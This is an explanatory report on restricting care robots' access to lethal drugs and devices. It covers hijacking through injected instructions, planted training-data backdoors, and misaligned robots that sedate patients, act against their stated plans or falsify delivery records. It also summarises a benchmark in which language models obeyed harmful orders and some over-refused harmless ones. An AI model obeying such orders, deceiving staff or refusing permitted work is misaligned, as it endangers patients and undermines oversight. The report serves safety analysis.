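# Limiting the lethal drugs and devices that AI-controlled robots can use in hospitals and care homes

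## What does it mean to limit the lethal equipment a robot can use?

Hospitals and care homes contain many things that can kill a patient, including concentrated drugs, infusion pumps, oxygen supplies and lifting hoists. AI-controlled robots are starting to work in the same rooms. A facility can try to make the robot's AI trustworthy. It can also arrange the building, the drug supply and the equipment so that the robot cannot use the lethal items, or can use them only within fixed limits. Engineers and pharmacists have long restricted human staff in this way, but restricting a robot raises new problems, mainly because the robot may not be trying to do the job its operators gave it.

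Suppose a robot brings a syringe to a patient who is already connected to an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. To make the robot unable to kill the patient, whatever its AI decides, four conditions must all hold, because the robot could kill the patient if any one of them failed. First, the syringe must contain nothing that could kill this patient, or the robot must be unable to empty it, or its tip must not fit the line in the patient's arm. Second, the pump must ignore the robot's commands or accept them only up to a safe dose. Third, tubing that comes out of the pump must shut itself off. Fourth, the robot's arm must be too weak to cause serious injury.

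Each of these conditions concerns a syringe, a pump, a tube or a motor, not the robot's intentions. Some of the parts already exist for use by people. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* gives examples including feeding syringes that will not connect to an intravenous line, and tubing that automatically stops the flow when someone removes it from the pump. (ECRI is a patient-safety organisation, and the article appeared in the bulletin of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, or ISMP.) No such part can make a robot deliver a drug that the patient needs, so a robot could still harm a patient by neglect, however well the restrictions work.

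### The terms

A *care robot* is a robot working in a hospital or care home whose actions are chosen at least partly by an AI model. For example, a cart is a care robot if a language model decides which errand it runs next, but not if it only follows a painted line along a corridor.

A *lethal actuator* is any drug, device or mechanism through which a robot's movement or command could kill a patient. Engineers normally use "actuator" only for the parts that make a machine move. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), for example, covers electric motors and fluid power under that term. The wider sense used here includes things that are not part of the robot, such as a syringe or a pump. The accelerator pedal of a running car is an everyday example, because anything able to press it a few centimetres can kill, with the car supplying the rest of the force.

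What is lethal depends on the patient. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the example of a robot serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and they judge it infeasible to list every such constraint in advance. Drugs are even harder to list than peanuts, because the same dose can treat one patient and kill another. A facility's list of lethal actuators will therefore always be incomplete, but it can still cover the items that would endanger almost anyone.

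An *interlock* prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, the American safety standard described in the FDA's *Microwave Ovens* requires every oven to have two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves the moment the latch releases or the door opens, whatever the cook's reason for opening it. The standard also requires a monitoring system that stops the oven if one or both interlocks fail.

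A smart pump checks the dose a nurse enters against limits the hospital has stored. *Making Healthcare Safer III* (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020) describes two kinds of limit. At a *soft limit*, the pump warns that the dose is outside the expected range, but the nurse can override the warning without changing anything. At a *hard limit*, the infusion cannot go ahead until someone reprograms the pump.

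### Why the cause of the danger matters less than it seems

An *environment-side safeguard* is a restriction in the building, drug supply or equipment, such as a locked drug drawer, that applies no matter what the robot's AI decides. A *model-side safeguard* is training, a filter or an instruction, such as telling the robot never to open the drawer, meant to make the AI choose safe actions.

Two different things can go wrong with the AI. In a *misaligned robot*, the AI pursues something its operators did not intend. Sinha and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the person giving the instructions means well. For example, a robot told to keep a ward quiet overnight might sedate the patients because its AI judges that to be the surest method. They add that a robot can produce a sensible-sounding plan and then act against it, in which case staff would learn little about its behaviour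 from reading the plan.

A *hijacked robot* is one whose commands an attacker issues or shapes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the standard account of one form of hijacking, in which an attacker places malicious instructions in material the AI will read while working, such as an email, a file or a website. This can work because current systems generally feed trusted instructions and outside data to the model as a single input, without clearly separating them. An attacker can also hijack a robot by breaking into its connection to the remote computers that run its model. A malicious employee who orders the robot to do harm also counts as a hijacker.

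It can be hard to tell a misaligned robot from a hijacked one. Sinha and colleagues describe robots that inherit hidden flaws that an attacker planted in the underlying model's training data. On the ward, such a robot would look misaligned rather than hijacked. A robot that is neither misaligned nor hijacked can still be dangerous if a sensor fails. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, treats local faults, cyberattacks and unsafe decisions together because any of them can cause real-world harm.

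Anyone building a model-side safeguard needs to know whether the danger comes from the robot's own goals or from someone hijacking it, because better training may improve a robot's goals but does nothing about a stolen password, and a secure network does not correct bad goals. An environment-side safeguard does not depend on the cause. For example, a syringe that is incompatible with a line will not fit it, whether the robot is misaligned, hijacked or confused.

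McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, and finds the two disciplines still poorly integrated. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose a way to join them. Their method starts from the losses to prevent and works down to the vulnerable system states that allow them, whereas traditional security analysis starts from the threat. At the bedside, an analyst using this method would start with "a lethal dose reaches the patient" and ask what about the room permits that before asking who might cause it.

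All this holds only if the safeguard is out of reach of whatever has gone wrong. If a dose limit is stored on a computer that the attacker also controls, it is no longer a fixed feature of the room, and it then matters very much who the attacker is.

### Remove, block, warn, train

Safety engineers rank safeguards. The older American military standard *MIL-STD-882C* gives the simplest version of the ranking. Engineers first design for minimum risk, removing the hazard if they can. They then add safety devices to block it, then devices to warn people, and finally procedures and training. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), splits the design step in two and keeps the order. Under this edition, engineers may not record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings. Where a hazard could cause death, they should avoid relying on signs, procedures,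 training and protective equipment alone.

The table applies the order to a hospital, with examples from ECRI. The right-hand column is an inference from how each safeguard works.

| Step | Hospital example | What the safeguard depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The ward does not stock certain high-risk drugs | Someone keeps the stock list short |
| Block | A feeding syringe does not fit an intravenous line | The right part is in place and intact |
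| Warn | A smart pump shows a soft-limit warning | The user notices, believes it and wants to avoid the harm |
| Train | Staff take a yearly competency test | The user remembers the lesson and chooses to follow it |

ISMP classifies restricted drug storage as a barrier and does not list removal as a separate step. At the bedside, restricted storage has the same effect as removal, because the drug is not there.

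The steps are in this order because the upper ones depend less on people. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, written for workplaces in general, rates removal, substitution and engineering controls as more effective because they work without much human involvement. It adds that the best engineering controls block the hazard at its source and prevent users from interfering with them, which is close to what a robot-proof drug cabinet would need to do. The NCPS, the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, lists interlocks among its "stronger actions" because they do not rely on anyone's memory or vigilance. It places software changes only in the middle group, alongside checklists.

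The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers of medical devices to follow a similar order, with safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information and training. It counts alarms as protective measures, whereas the American military standard ranks them a step lower. A facility that buys equipment for a robot to operate would do well to ask whether a "protective measure" physically prevents harm or only sounds an alarm.

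The Department of Defense has a further rule for software that suits care robots well. Past records can't show how likely a given piece of software is to fail, so engineers using the standard grade software by how bad the outcome could be and how much control it has over the hardware. Software has the highest grade of control if it runs dangerous hardware and nothing else can intervene. Two grades down is software that can issue a command but needs a person or another system to complete it. A hospital likewise cannot reliably estimate the chance that a robot's AI will pursue the wrong goal, but it can decide how much the AI controls.

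One weakness of the ranking is that much of it rests on judgement. *Preventing Medication Errors* (National Academies, 2007) reviewed the error-reduction strategies of ten organisations and found that most of the proposed measures drew on expert opinion. Another weakness is that the ranking assumes the danger comes from human fallibility. ECRI puts automation in the top band because a machine that copies a dose from the patient's record to the pump does not get tired or misread handwriting. By that logic a care robot would itself be a safeguard, but the logic holds only while the automatic system does what its makers intended.

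### Checking before the act

Hospital staff can send back the wrong blanket if a robot fetches it, but once a drug is in a patient's bloodstream, they may not have an antidote and may have very little time to act. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots with AI that writes computer code, which can work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer that limits the damage it can do. A robot's physical actions can't be contained this way, and many can't be undone, so they have to be checked beforehand.

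Wang and colleagues' own system, Thea, is an example. A language model controls a robot by calling tools one at a time. Before the robot's base moves, separate software takes a new reading of the distance to nearby obstacles. The software blocks the move if no direction is clear, and shortens it if the path is clear for only part of the way. Wang and colleagues write that the model "can neither skip nor persuade" these checks. The checks are a stronger limit than an instruction to the model, but a weaker one than a locked drawer because they run as part of the robot's own control system. They also cover little of what a hospital would need, since Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people as unsolved.

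Monitoring does not remove the need for such checks. A separate survey with the same main title as the Shanghai monograph, *Physical AI* (2026), points out that detection prevents harm only if someone has a feasible way to intervene in time. For example, a camera recording of a fatal injection may help investigators afterwards without giving staff a chance to stop it.

### Honest error and other causes

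Nearly all the evidence on these safeguards comes from people who were trying to do the right thing. A nurse who enters a dose ten times too high is usually glad when the pump will not start. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by an AI search company, lists assumptions that designers of desktop computers have made about human users: most act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and people act fairly slowly. These assumptions mostly hold for hospital staff too, but none of them is safe to make about a misaligned or hijacked robot.

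A care facility has to judge how far evidence about honest human error applies to a robot that may be causing harm deliberately. Of the measures in the table, warnings and training depend on a user who wants to avoid the harm, so their record among nurses may be almost no guide to a robot that is pursuing something else. Removal and blocking don't depend on the user's wishes, so the evidence for them should carry over better. It may still overstate how well they would work on a robot, because a person who makes a slip and meets a block generally stops and corrects it, while a robot with a harmful goal might look for another route.

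Nurses and doctors need access to dangerous drugs, sometimes within seconds, and any restriction on them has to allow for this. A robot that delivers linen does not need these drugs, so a hospital can deny it access with little effect on anyone's treatment.

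## Which dangerous drugs and devices can hospital robots reach today?

Most robots working in hospitals in late 2026 carry things from place to place. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues spent 53 hours watching nurses at a large teaching hospital in New England, mostly in 2023. They had planned to record how nurses used robots, among other things, but saw so few examples that they studied the obstacles to using them instead. They concluded that robots currently suit background jobs best. Since then, AI models have taken more control of some delivery robots, and developers have tried humanoid robots in a pharmacy and at an operating table.

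### Delivery robots

Aethon's TUG is a self-driving cart. *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (Catholic Health Association, 2023) describes six TUGs that deliver medicines, supplies, meals and laundry at a hospital in Festus, Missouri. Aethon does the mapping and programming, so a TUG mostly follows instructions that people wrote and may not count as a care robot. An attacker could still hijack one, and security researchers have found flaws in TUGs that would have allowed this. *Robots join the workforce at the new Stanford Hospital* (Sashin, 2019) describes 23 delivery robots that also travel on pre-programmed routes.

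Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, depends much more on AI. American hospitals rent about 100 Moxis from Diligent Robotics, according to Open Magazine's *Renting Robots Is the Future*. The company's customer counts are hard to reconcile. Diligent Robotics (2025) claimed more than 30 health systems in July 2025, while Diligent Robotics (2026) reported more than 25 hospitals in August 2026. That month the company began supplying Moxi 2.0, which has what it calls a world model, a learned model of the robot's surroundings. Diligent trains this model on data from the whole fleet to improve how the robots navigate, complete tasks and adapt, so Moxi 2.0 is a care robot.

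Diligent also advertises that Moxi 2.0 resolves more unusual situations without help, and that it can finish a task without Wi-Fi because its control software runs on board. Working offline is useful in a building with patchy reception, but it also means that staff who suspected a fault could not count on stopping the robot by switching off the hospital network. They would need another way to stop it, such as a stop button.

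Other hospitals are giving robots a wider range of errands. A robot nicknamed Turbo Teddy fetches medicines at a children's hospital in Tampa (Plasencia, *Meet Turbo Teddy*, 2026). Robots elsewhere carry specimens to laboratories and move empty beds between floors (PYMNTS, *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, 2026).

Some of the plans extend to care homes and to contact with patients. Diligent intends to expand into housing for older people, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported. Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* describes a German project to convert an existing robot, the Workerbot9, to support nursing staff and entertain patients. A robot that entertains patients spends time at the bedside, within reach of any drugs and devices there, whereas a delivery robot can wait in the corridor.

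### Robots in the pharmacy

Pharmacies have used robots for longer, mostly fixed machines running set programs. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, has had one since 2008. It pulls, sorts and packages medicines for nurses without anyone having to intervene, using barcodes and data from the patient-record system. It has filled millions of doses. Such a machine has no goals that could go wrong, but anyone able to tamper with the data it receives could change what it packs.

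A newer kind of machine prepares the drugs. *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a robot at a Beijing hospital that mixes drugs into bags of fluid for infusion, a job known as compounding. Its three arms, which sit behind glass, hold the bag, the drug vial and the syringe. A pharmacist fills the machine's drawers and records the name and quantity of each item. When a prescription arrives, the pharmacist taps a screen and the arms prepare the infusion.

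The Beijing robot still relies largely on programmed procedures, and commercial trials began only in 2025. Someone must enter details of each new medicine, including its container, dosage and compatibility, before the robot can handle it. The manufacturer, Meilan, hopes to add AI by the end of 2026 so that the robot can recognise variations in containers and coordinate its arms more flexibly. Its founder, Fu Xiaoyang, says a pharmacist would have to approve each of the upgraded system's handling plans before compounding starts. This approval would catch a bad plan but would not show whether the robot followed the approved plan correctly.

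A humanoid robot has started work in the outpatient pharmacy of Guangming Hospital of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Shanghai. Han (韩, 2026), in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！* ("Robots enter the pharmacy, large models enter the system"), describes how it finds medicine boxes by sight, picks them up, puts them in a small cart and takes them to the restocking point of an automatic dispensing machine. The boxes vary in size and position, so the robot has to adjust its movements as it works. Its developer, Jianhui, is training it to fill prescriptions and to hand out medicines at the counter, but it does not do either yet. Much of Han's account comes from the company, and Han gives no error rate.

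Jianhui has also connected DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to its dispensing and maintenance software. The company says the model can help identify and match medicines. An AI model can therefore influence which drug a patient receives without controlling a robot's body.

Delivery robots may soon be more closely connected to pharmacy equipment. On 3 December 2026, BD, a large medical technology company that makes dispensing cabinets and infusion pumps, announced that it and Diligent were exploring the use of robots in pharmacy (BD, 2026). A robot that can signal a cabinet to release drugs has much more access to them than one that only carries a locked drawer, so a hospital should make a new decision about access whenever it adds such a connection, even if the robot stays the same.

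### Humanoids at the operating table

No robot described so far touches the inside of a patient's body. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) describes a humanoid that removed the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robot, a commercially available Unitree G1, from a console. As the surgeon moved a pair of hand controllers, software calculated the wrist movements needed to make the instrument tips follow. The software also had to keep each instrument pivoting around the small hole where it entered the pig's body. It did this using cameras and calculation, whereas purpose-built surgical robots usually use a mechanical constraint.

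Both operations succeeded. The surgeon actively controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the first and 32 minutes in the second. Engineers and surgeons had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. During the second, a little bile spilled and the liver bled slightly. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed about 1.3 millimetres from a straight path and about 10 millimetres from a circular one, whereas clinical surgical robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre.

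Accounts of the experiment differ on how much the humanoids did. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two humanoids performing one of the two operations side by side. The scientific paper by Liang and colleagues, which is more reliable on this point, reports that a second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation, and that a human assistant gave most of the bedside help in both.

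A person decided every surgical step, so the experiment shows what the robot's body can do but reveals very little about what an AI model could do with it. A robot under a surgeon's full control cannot be misaligned, because no AI is choosing its actions. Someone could still hijack it, because the surgeon's commands reach it over a network. The university's engineers eventually want to build an autonomous surgical assistant, and they expect humanoids to assist at operations before performing them by remote control.

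*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model of robot in a smaller role. A person remotely controlled the robot as it held a camera inside the nose of a dead body while a surgeon operated on the sinuses. The picture stayed steady throughout, but the surgeon could see from the image that the robot was sometimes pressing hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have been risky in a living patient. The operator could not feel this pressure through the controls, so even a robot holding only a camera could injure a patient without anyone intending it.

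### Two policies on carrying dangerous drugs

Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire acquired three TUGs to carry medicines from its pharmacy to a new building. Two run on a schedule, and the third works within the pharmacy and takes one-off requests. According to Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery*, the TUGs do not carry controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, which the law restricts because people misuse them. Only designated staff can open the locked drawers, and only in designated places.

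This restriction is the hospital's choice, since Aethon's *Change Healthcare* lists controlled substances among the things a TUG can deliver. Dartmouth is not the only cautious hospital. Pharmacy Times' *Robot Delivers Hospital Pharmacy's Drugs to Nurses* quotes a St. Elizabeth spokesman who said the hospital's TUG carried antibiotics and similar medicines but no narcotics. Nurses there needed both a password and a fingerprint to open the drawers.

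Diligent Robotics, by contrast, advertises that its Moxi robot is authorised to carry high-risk or tightly controlled drugs, including narcotics and chemotherapy for children, through what it calls "secure workflows". The company does not explain what these are. It quotes the chief pharmacist of one customer, Rochester Regional Health, who praises Moxi's medicine deliveries but does not mention narcotics or chemotherapy, so the claim about those drugs is the manufacturer's own. A hospital considering the same arrangement would want to know who can open the drawer and how much control the robot's software has over the lock.

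Dartmouth's ban on controlled drugs is less protective than it looks, because the law classifies these drugs by their risk of misuse, not their risk of death. According to guidelines from ASHP (2021), the American association of health-system pharmacists, such rules are meant to prevent diversion, which is the theft or misuse of controlled drugs. Diversion can leave patients in pain, expose them to contaminated needles and lead to staff working while impaired. Insulin is not a controlled substance in the United States, although a mistake with it can kill. To limit robots' access to lethal drugs, a hospital needs a separate list based on how much harm each drug could do.

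Dartmouth's locked drawers matter more for this purpose because they apply to every drug on board. A TUG has no arm, so it can't reach drugs in a closed drawer. Moxi has an arm, so keeping it away from the drugs depends more on the lock. Aethon's *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot* describes a newer model with a steel cabinet that staff open with a PIN and a fingerprint, and a chain-of-custody feature that can be turned on or off. A hospital should find out who can change settings like this one, and whether the robot's own software can change them too.

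### By hand, by network and through people

A care facility can sort its lethal drugs and devices by how a robot would reach them. This is more useful than only listing them, because each route needs a different safeguard. A lock can stop a robot from physically taking a drug, but it can't block a network command, and neither a lock nor a firewall can stop a nurse from trusting a wrong label.

A robot with an arm could handle syringes, vials, infusion tubing and the valves on an oxygen supply if it were close enough and had enough dexterity. Dexterity is still a limit. The San Diego team had to build adapters before their humanoid could hold surgical instruments. But Cho and colleagues also cite experiments on mannequins in which people remotely controlled humanoids to pump air into the lungs with a hand-squeezed bag and carry out ultrasound-guided procedures. So the hardware can already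 do some bedside work when a person makes the decisions. A software update could make robots more dexterous, so a facility that relied on their clumsiness for safety could lose that protection.

Robots could reach infusion pumps, ventilators, dispensing cabinets, lifts and doors **by network command**. They already operate lifts and doors. Dartmouth's TUG robots open the door of the pharmacy receiving area, and Diligent had counted 125,000 lift rides by its robots as of July 2025. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) describes how the lift company adapted a Swiss hospital so that robots can move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste around it more easily. A door is not usually lethal in itself, but opening one can give a robot access to lethal drugs if nothing else secures them.

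Pumps and ventilators are far more dangerous to connect, but a delivery robot can do its job without communicating with either, so a hospital can refuse the connection. It should also check for indirect routes, because some pumps already receive dose settings electronically from the patient's record. A robot that could edit the record, or get another program to edit it, might change a dose without sending a command to the pump.

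A robot can cause a death without touching the patient or any device if someone uses what it delivers or acts on information it provides. The clearest example is the compounding robot, which works behind glass and can't reach anyone, but fills bags that a nurse will connect to patients' veins. The nurse can check the label on a bag but usually can't tell by looking whether the clear fluid inside matches it. A sealed box of tablets is easier to check because it still has the manufacturer's label and barcode. Similarly, if a language model matches a prescription to the wrong drug, the pharmacist has to notice the mistake.

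### Harms that restricting access does not prevent

Even a robot with no access to drugs or medical devices could hurt someone, because it has weight and motors and works among people who may be unable to move out of its way.

The energy in a collision depends on the robot's mass and the square of its speed (E = ½mv²). A robot that weighs 150 kilograms with its load has 75 joules of energy at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, but only about 19 joules at half that speed. Slowing down near people is therefore very effective. In one version of this, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows as the gap closes and stops before contact.

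A slow robot can still crush someone against a wall, so engineers use power and force limiting, which allows contact but caps how hard the robot can push or strike. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that share a space with workers, bases its contact limits on the pain thresholds of healthy adults. Patients are often frail, and a push that annoys a factory worker could make an old person fall and break a hip. Hospitals would therefore need lower limits than factories, and a robot holding an instrument inside the body would need even lower ones.

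Force limits can also make a robot less useful. A robot that moves beds, for example, has to push hard. The humanoid that operated on the pigs weighs 60 pounds, against about 1,800 for a conventional surgical system, but the people who worked with it complained that it lacked strength and range of movement, which gives designers a reason to make the next one stronger. Speed limits involve a similar trade-off. Diligent says its first robots often had to move conservatively in crowded corridors, and that better sensors and models let Moxi 2.0 move more confidently. If the AI model that might go wrong also judges what speed is safe, the speed limit is only a model-side safeguard.

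A robot could also harm a patient with furniture, bedding, hot drinks or food, which a hospital can't lock up as it does drugs. An arm that can lift a box of medicine can lift many other things of the same weight. A weak arm, a short reach, or a rule that keeps the robot out of patients' rooms when no staff are present would reduce this risk. The rule works best if the door won't open for the robot unless staff are present.

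A robot can also do harm through false records, without handling a drug or device. Diligent offers hospitals time-stamped proof of each delivery, and staff who have it may reasonably stop checking deliveries themselves. If the robot's software recorded a delivery that never happened, a nurse might assume that the medicine had arrived and that a colleague had given it to the patient. A separate record, such as a scan by the nurse who receives the drug, would expose the false entry.

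A robot can also do harm by not acting. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite research linking missed nursing care to higher patient death rates. That research concerns overstretched nurses, but a patient who misses a dose because of a robot is in the same position. If a misaligned robot were merely slow, staff might not recognise the cause, because a robot with a flat battery would look much the same.

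The danger grows as hospitals come to depend on their robots. Children's Hospital Los Angeles says its Moxi robots have made more than 40,000 deliveries, by its count equal to over 16,000 hours of staff time, or about 24 minutes per delivery. Rochester Regional Health uses Moxi to bring medicines during off-hour shifts, when fewer staff are available to fetch them. In Beijing, the compounding robot cuts the staff needed for that work by more than 80 percent, according to Wang and Zhang, so a hospital that reduced its staff by that much would have few people left to mix drugs by hand if the machine stopped. The remedy is to have someone who notices late deliveries and enough trained staff to do the job without the robot.

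### Which robots could do the most harm?

The table ranks the robots by how much harm each could do if an AI model controlled it and turned harmful, whether or not an AI model controls it today. The ranking is a judgement based on how many patients each robot could affect and how likely someone is to notice in time.

| Rank | Robot | Use in late 2026 | What chooses its actions now | Most serious harm |
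|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enclosed compounding robot | Commercial trials | Mostly fixed programs | Wrong contents in many patients' infusion bags |
| 2 | Humanoid at the operating table | Trials on pigs and a dead body | A person, by remote control | Fatal injury to the patient on the table |
| 3 | Pharmacy robot handling packaged medicines | Routine for fixed machines; one humanoid at work in Shanghai | Fixed programs; AI in the humanoid | Wrong medicine supplied to many patients |
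| 4 | Moxi | Routine | AI, within assigned errands | High-risk drugs delayed or sent to the wrong place; collision |
| 5 | TUG | Routine | Mostly fixed programs | Medicines delayed or sent to the wrong place; collision |

The compounding robot ranks above the surgical humanoid because its errors would be harder to notice. A surgical team would know within seconds that a robot had injured the patient and could pull it away, although perhaps too late. A wrongly filled bag might go to a ward hours before anyone used it, and doctors could wrongly attribute the first deaths to illness. Pharmacy robots that handle packaged medicines could affect just as many people, but pharmacists and nurses have a better chance of catching a wrong box.

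Moxi ranks above the TUG in the table because it has an arm and, according to Diligent, carries more dangerous cargo. A hospital could lower Moxi's rank by adopting Dartmouth's drawer rules and keeping the most lethal drugs off the robot. A TUG with unlocked drawers and no limits on its cargo would rank higher than it does now.

AI models already control robots in the lower part of the table. Programs and people still control those at the top, though Meilan's planned upgrade and the San Diego team's work on an autonomous assistant would change that. Hospitals still have time to decide what a compounding or surgical robot may do before an AI model runs it.

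## Can a robot be relied on to refuse harmful actions?

The evidence so far suggests that robots can't be relied on to refuse harmful actions. When two researchers gave harmful orders to 72 language models in a simulated patient room, even the best model complied with about 17 of the 270 orders. Newer models did better than older ones, and a model that refuses most harmful orders is worth having. But refusal only helps when the danger comes from an order that the model can recognise as harmful. A misaligned robot may do harm that nobody asked for, and an attacker who breaks into a robot's control system may be able to bypass its AI model.

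### Harmful orders in a simulated patient room

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had each large language model choose the actions of a mobile robot with an arm. The simulated room held three patients, a nurse, a visitor and several medical devices, including a life-support machine. The model could choose from 11 skills, which let it go to a place or an object, pick something up or release it, summarise a conversation or a patient's information, copy, change or delete records, switch a machine on or off, or do nothing.

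The researchers had an AI model write 30 harmful orders in each of nine categories: delaying an emergency response, discriminating between patients, physical abuse, mistreatment, breaches of privacy, damage to the hospital, obstructing staff, theft of supplies, and unauthorised use of medical devices. One order was for the robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm, and another was for it to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. A different AI model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. The *violation rate* is the share of a model's 270 responses that broke at least one principle.

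The average violation rate was 54.4 percent, or about 147 orders. The best model had a rate of 6.3 percent (about 17 orders) and the worst 98.1 percent (about 265 orders). Of the 72 models, 37 had rates above 50 percent.

Many of the 270 orders would embarrass or inconvenience a patient without endangering anyone, and the judge counted minor breaches as violations along with serious ones. But most model families were worse at refusing to tamper with medical devices or delay an emergency response than at refusing to steal supplies or damage the hospital.

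Nakao and Takemoto suggest that orders to steal or destroy are easier to recognise from their wording than orders to change a machine's settings, which sound like ordinary clinical work. A doctor could have a good reason to give one of the test orders, which is to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. Whether the order is harmful depends on who gave it and what the patient needs, and the model may not have that information. Better training can't supply it, but a hospital can make the machine accept changes only from an identified clinician.

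Harmful delays are harder to prevent, because a robot told to ignore an alarm can obey by doing nothing. Locking up drugs and devices does not prevent this or other harms by omission.

The robot's list of skills also matters. The robot could switch off a life-support machine by command only because switching machines on and off was one of its 11 skills. Deleting that skill would have removed the command from all 72 models, regardless of how good they were at refusing.

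At a violation rate of 6.3 percent, how often a robot would cause harm depends on how many harmful orders it receives. If staff or visitors gave it one a month, it would obey about three every four years. An attacker would try orders more often, and by picking them at random from the 270 would have a better than even chance of getting the best model to obey at least one within 11 attempts, since the chance of it refusing all 11 is 0.937^11, or about 49 percent.

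### Which models refused more often

The choice of model made a very large difference. The table gives the average for each main model family. The last column is calculated from the violation rate.

| Model family | Average violation rate | Equivalent number of orders out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13.5% | 36 |
| Gemini (Google) | 28.0% | 76 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 36.9% | 100 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 63.4% | 171 |
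| Gemma (Google) | 64.4% | 174 |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.7% | 218 |

The first three families are proprietary, meaning customers send their requests to the developer's computers. The other three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model and run it. Across all the models tested, the median violation rate was 23.7 percent for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8 percent for the 46 open-weight ones. Privacy rules often make it difficult for hospitals to send patients' information to an outside company, so the easiest models for them to use are the open-weight ones, which did worse in the test.

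Older models also tended to have higher violation rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3 percent, which raises the GPT average in the table. Among the open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto separated the effect of age from that of size. A model released one standard deviation later had a violation rate about 13 percentage points lower, and a model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a rate about 10 points lower. After they accounted for age and size, a model's family made almost no difference, though they compared only four families.

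Further training on medical material did not reliably make models safer. The researchers compared 14 medically trained models with the general models they were built from. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than the originals, and the average improvement of 3.4 percentage points was small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that this training rewards a model for answering clinical questions, not for refusing harmful requests. A hospital should not assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

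Reminding models to behave responsibly helped only a little. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder before and after each order for the 17 models whose violation rates were above 80 percent. Their average rate fell from 90.1 to 84.6 percent, or by about 15 orders out of 270. The best of the 17 still had a rate of 71.9 percent.

### The cost of caution

A model could get a perfect score on harmful orders by refusing everything. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto had an AI model rewrite each harmful order as a similar but harmless one. The 72 models refused an average of 11.9 percent of these, or about 32 of 270, so in most models a low violation rate did not come from refusing everything.

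Some of the more careful models also refused many harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3 percent. Across all 72 models, obeying harmful orders and refusing harmless ones were not linked, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that were better at refusing harmful orders tended to refuse more harmless ones. Each family had only seven models, so the pattern may not hold for later versions.

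With the reminder, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3 percent of harmless orders, up from 7.0 percent without it. A robot controlled by that model would have been almost useless, and patients would have had to wait for any medicines it was supposed to fetch. A hospital that changes a robot's instructions to make it safer needs to retest it on ordinary work.

### How much weight the test can bear

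The test measured only the models' plans. A simple program reported that every command had succeeded, whereas a real robot might drop the medicine or fail to reach the machine. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could. Reasoning might have helped some models identify harmful orders, so the results could understate how often robots with reasoning turned on would refuse them.

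Other features of the test make its results too optimistic. The model received each order by itself, in plain language, and nobody tried to disguise the order or overcome the model's refusals over a long conversation. Nakao and Takemoto did not test whether proprietary models would keep their advantage under a deliberate attack.

OpenAI's models wrote most of the orders, checked that they were harmful, wrote harmless versions of them and judged the responses, so a blind spot shared by those models could have affected every stage. The two researchers checked 45 responses themselves and broadly agreed with the models' judgments. Their check supports the large differences between the tested models more than the small ones.

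The newest model in the test came out in April 2026, and given the trend, the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But even a model that refused all 270 orders could have a true failure rate of about 1.1 percent on orders of the same kind, because a model that fails that often has a 5 percent chance of passing 270 tests in a row. A tester would need about 30,000 refusals in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 harmful orders. The test orders would also have to resemble the ones the robot will receive on the ward, which is difficult because some of those will come from attackers.

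Nakao and Takemoto conclude that, based on these results, even the models with the lowest violation rates should not be considered safe to control a robot around patients without supervision.

### When the model controls movement directly

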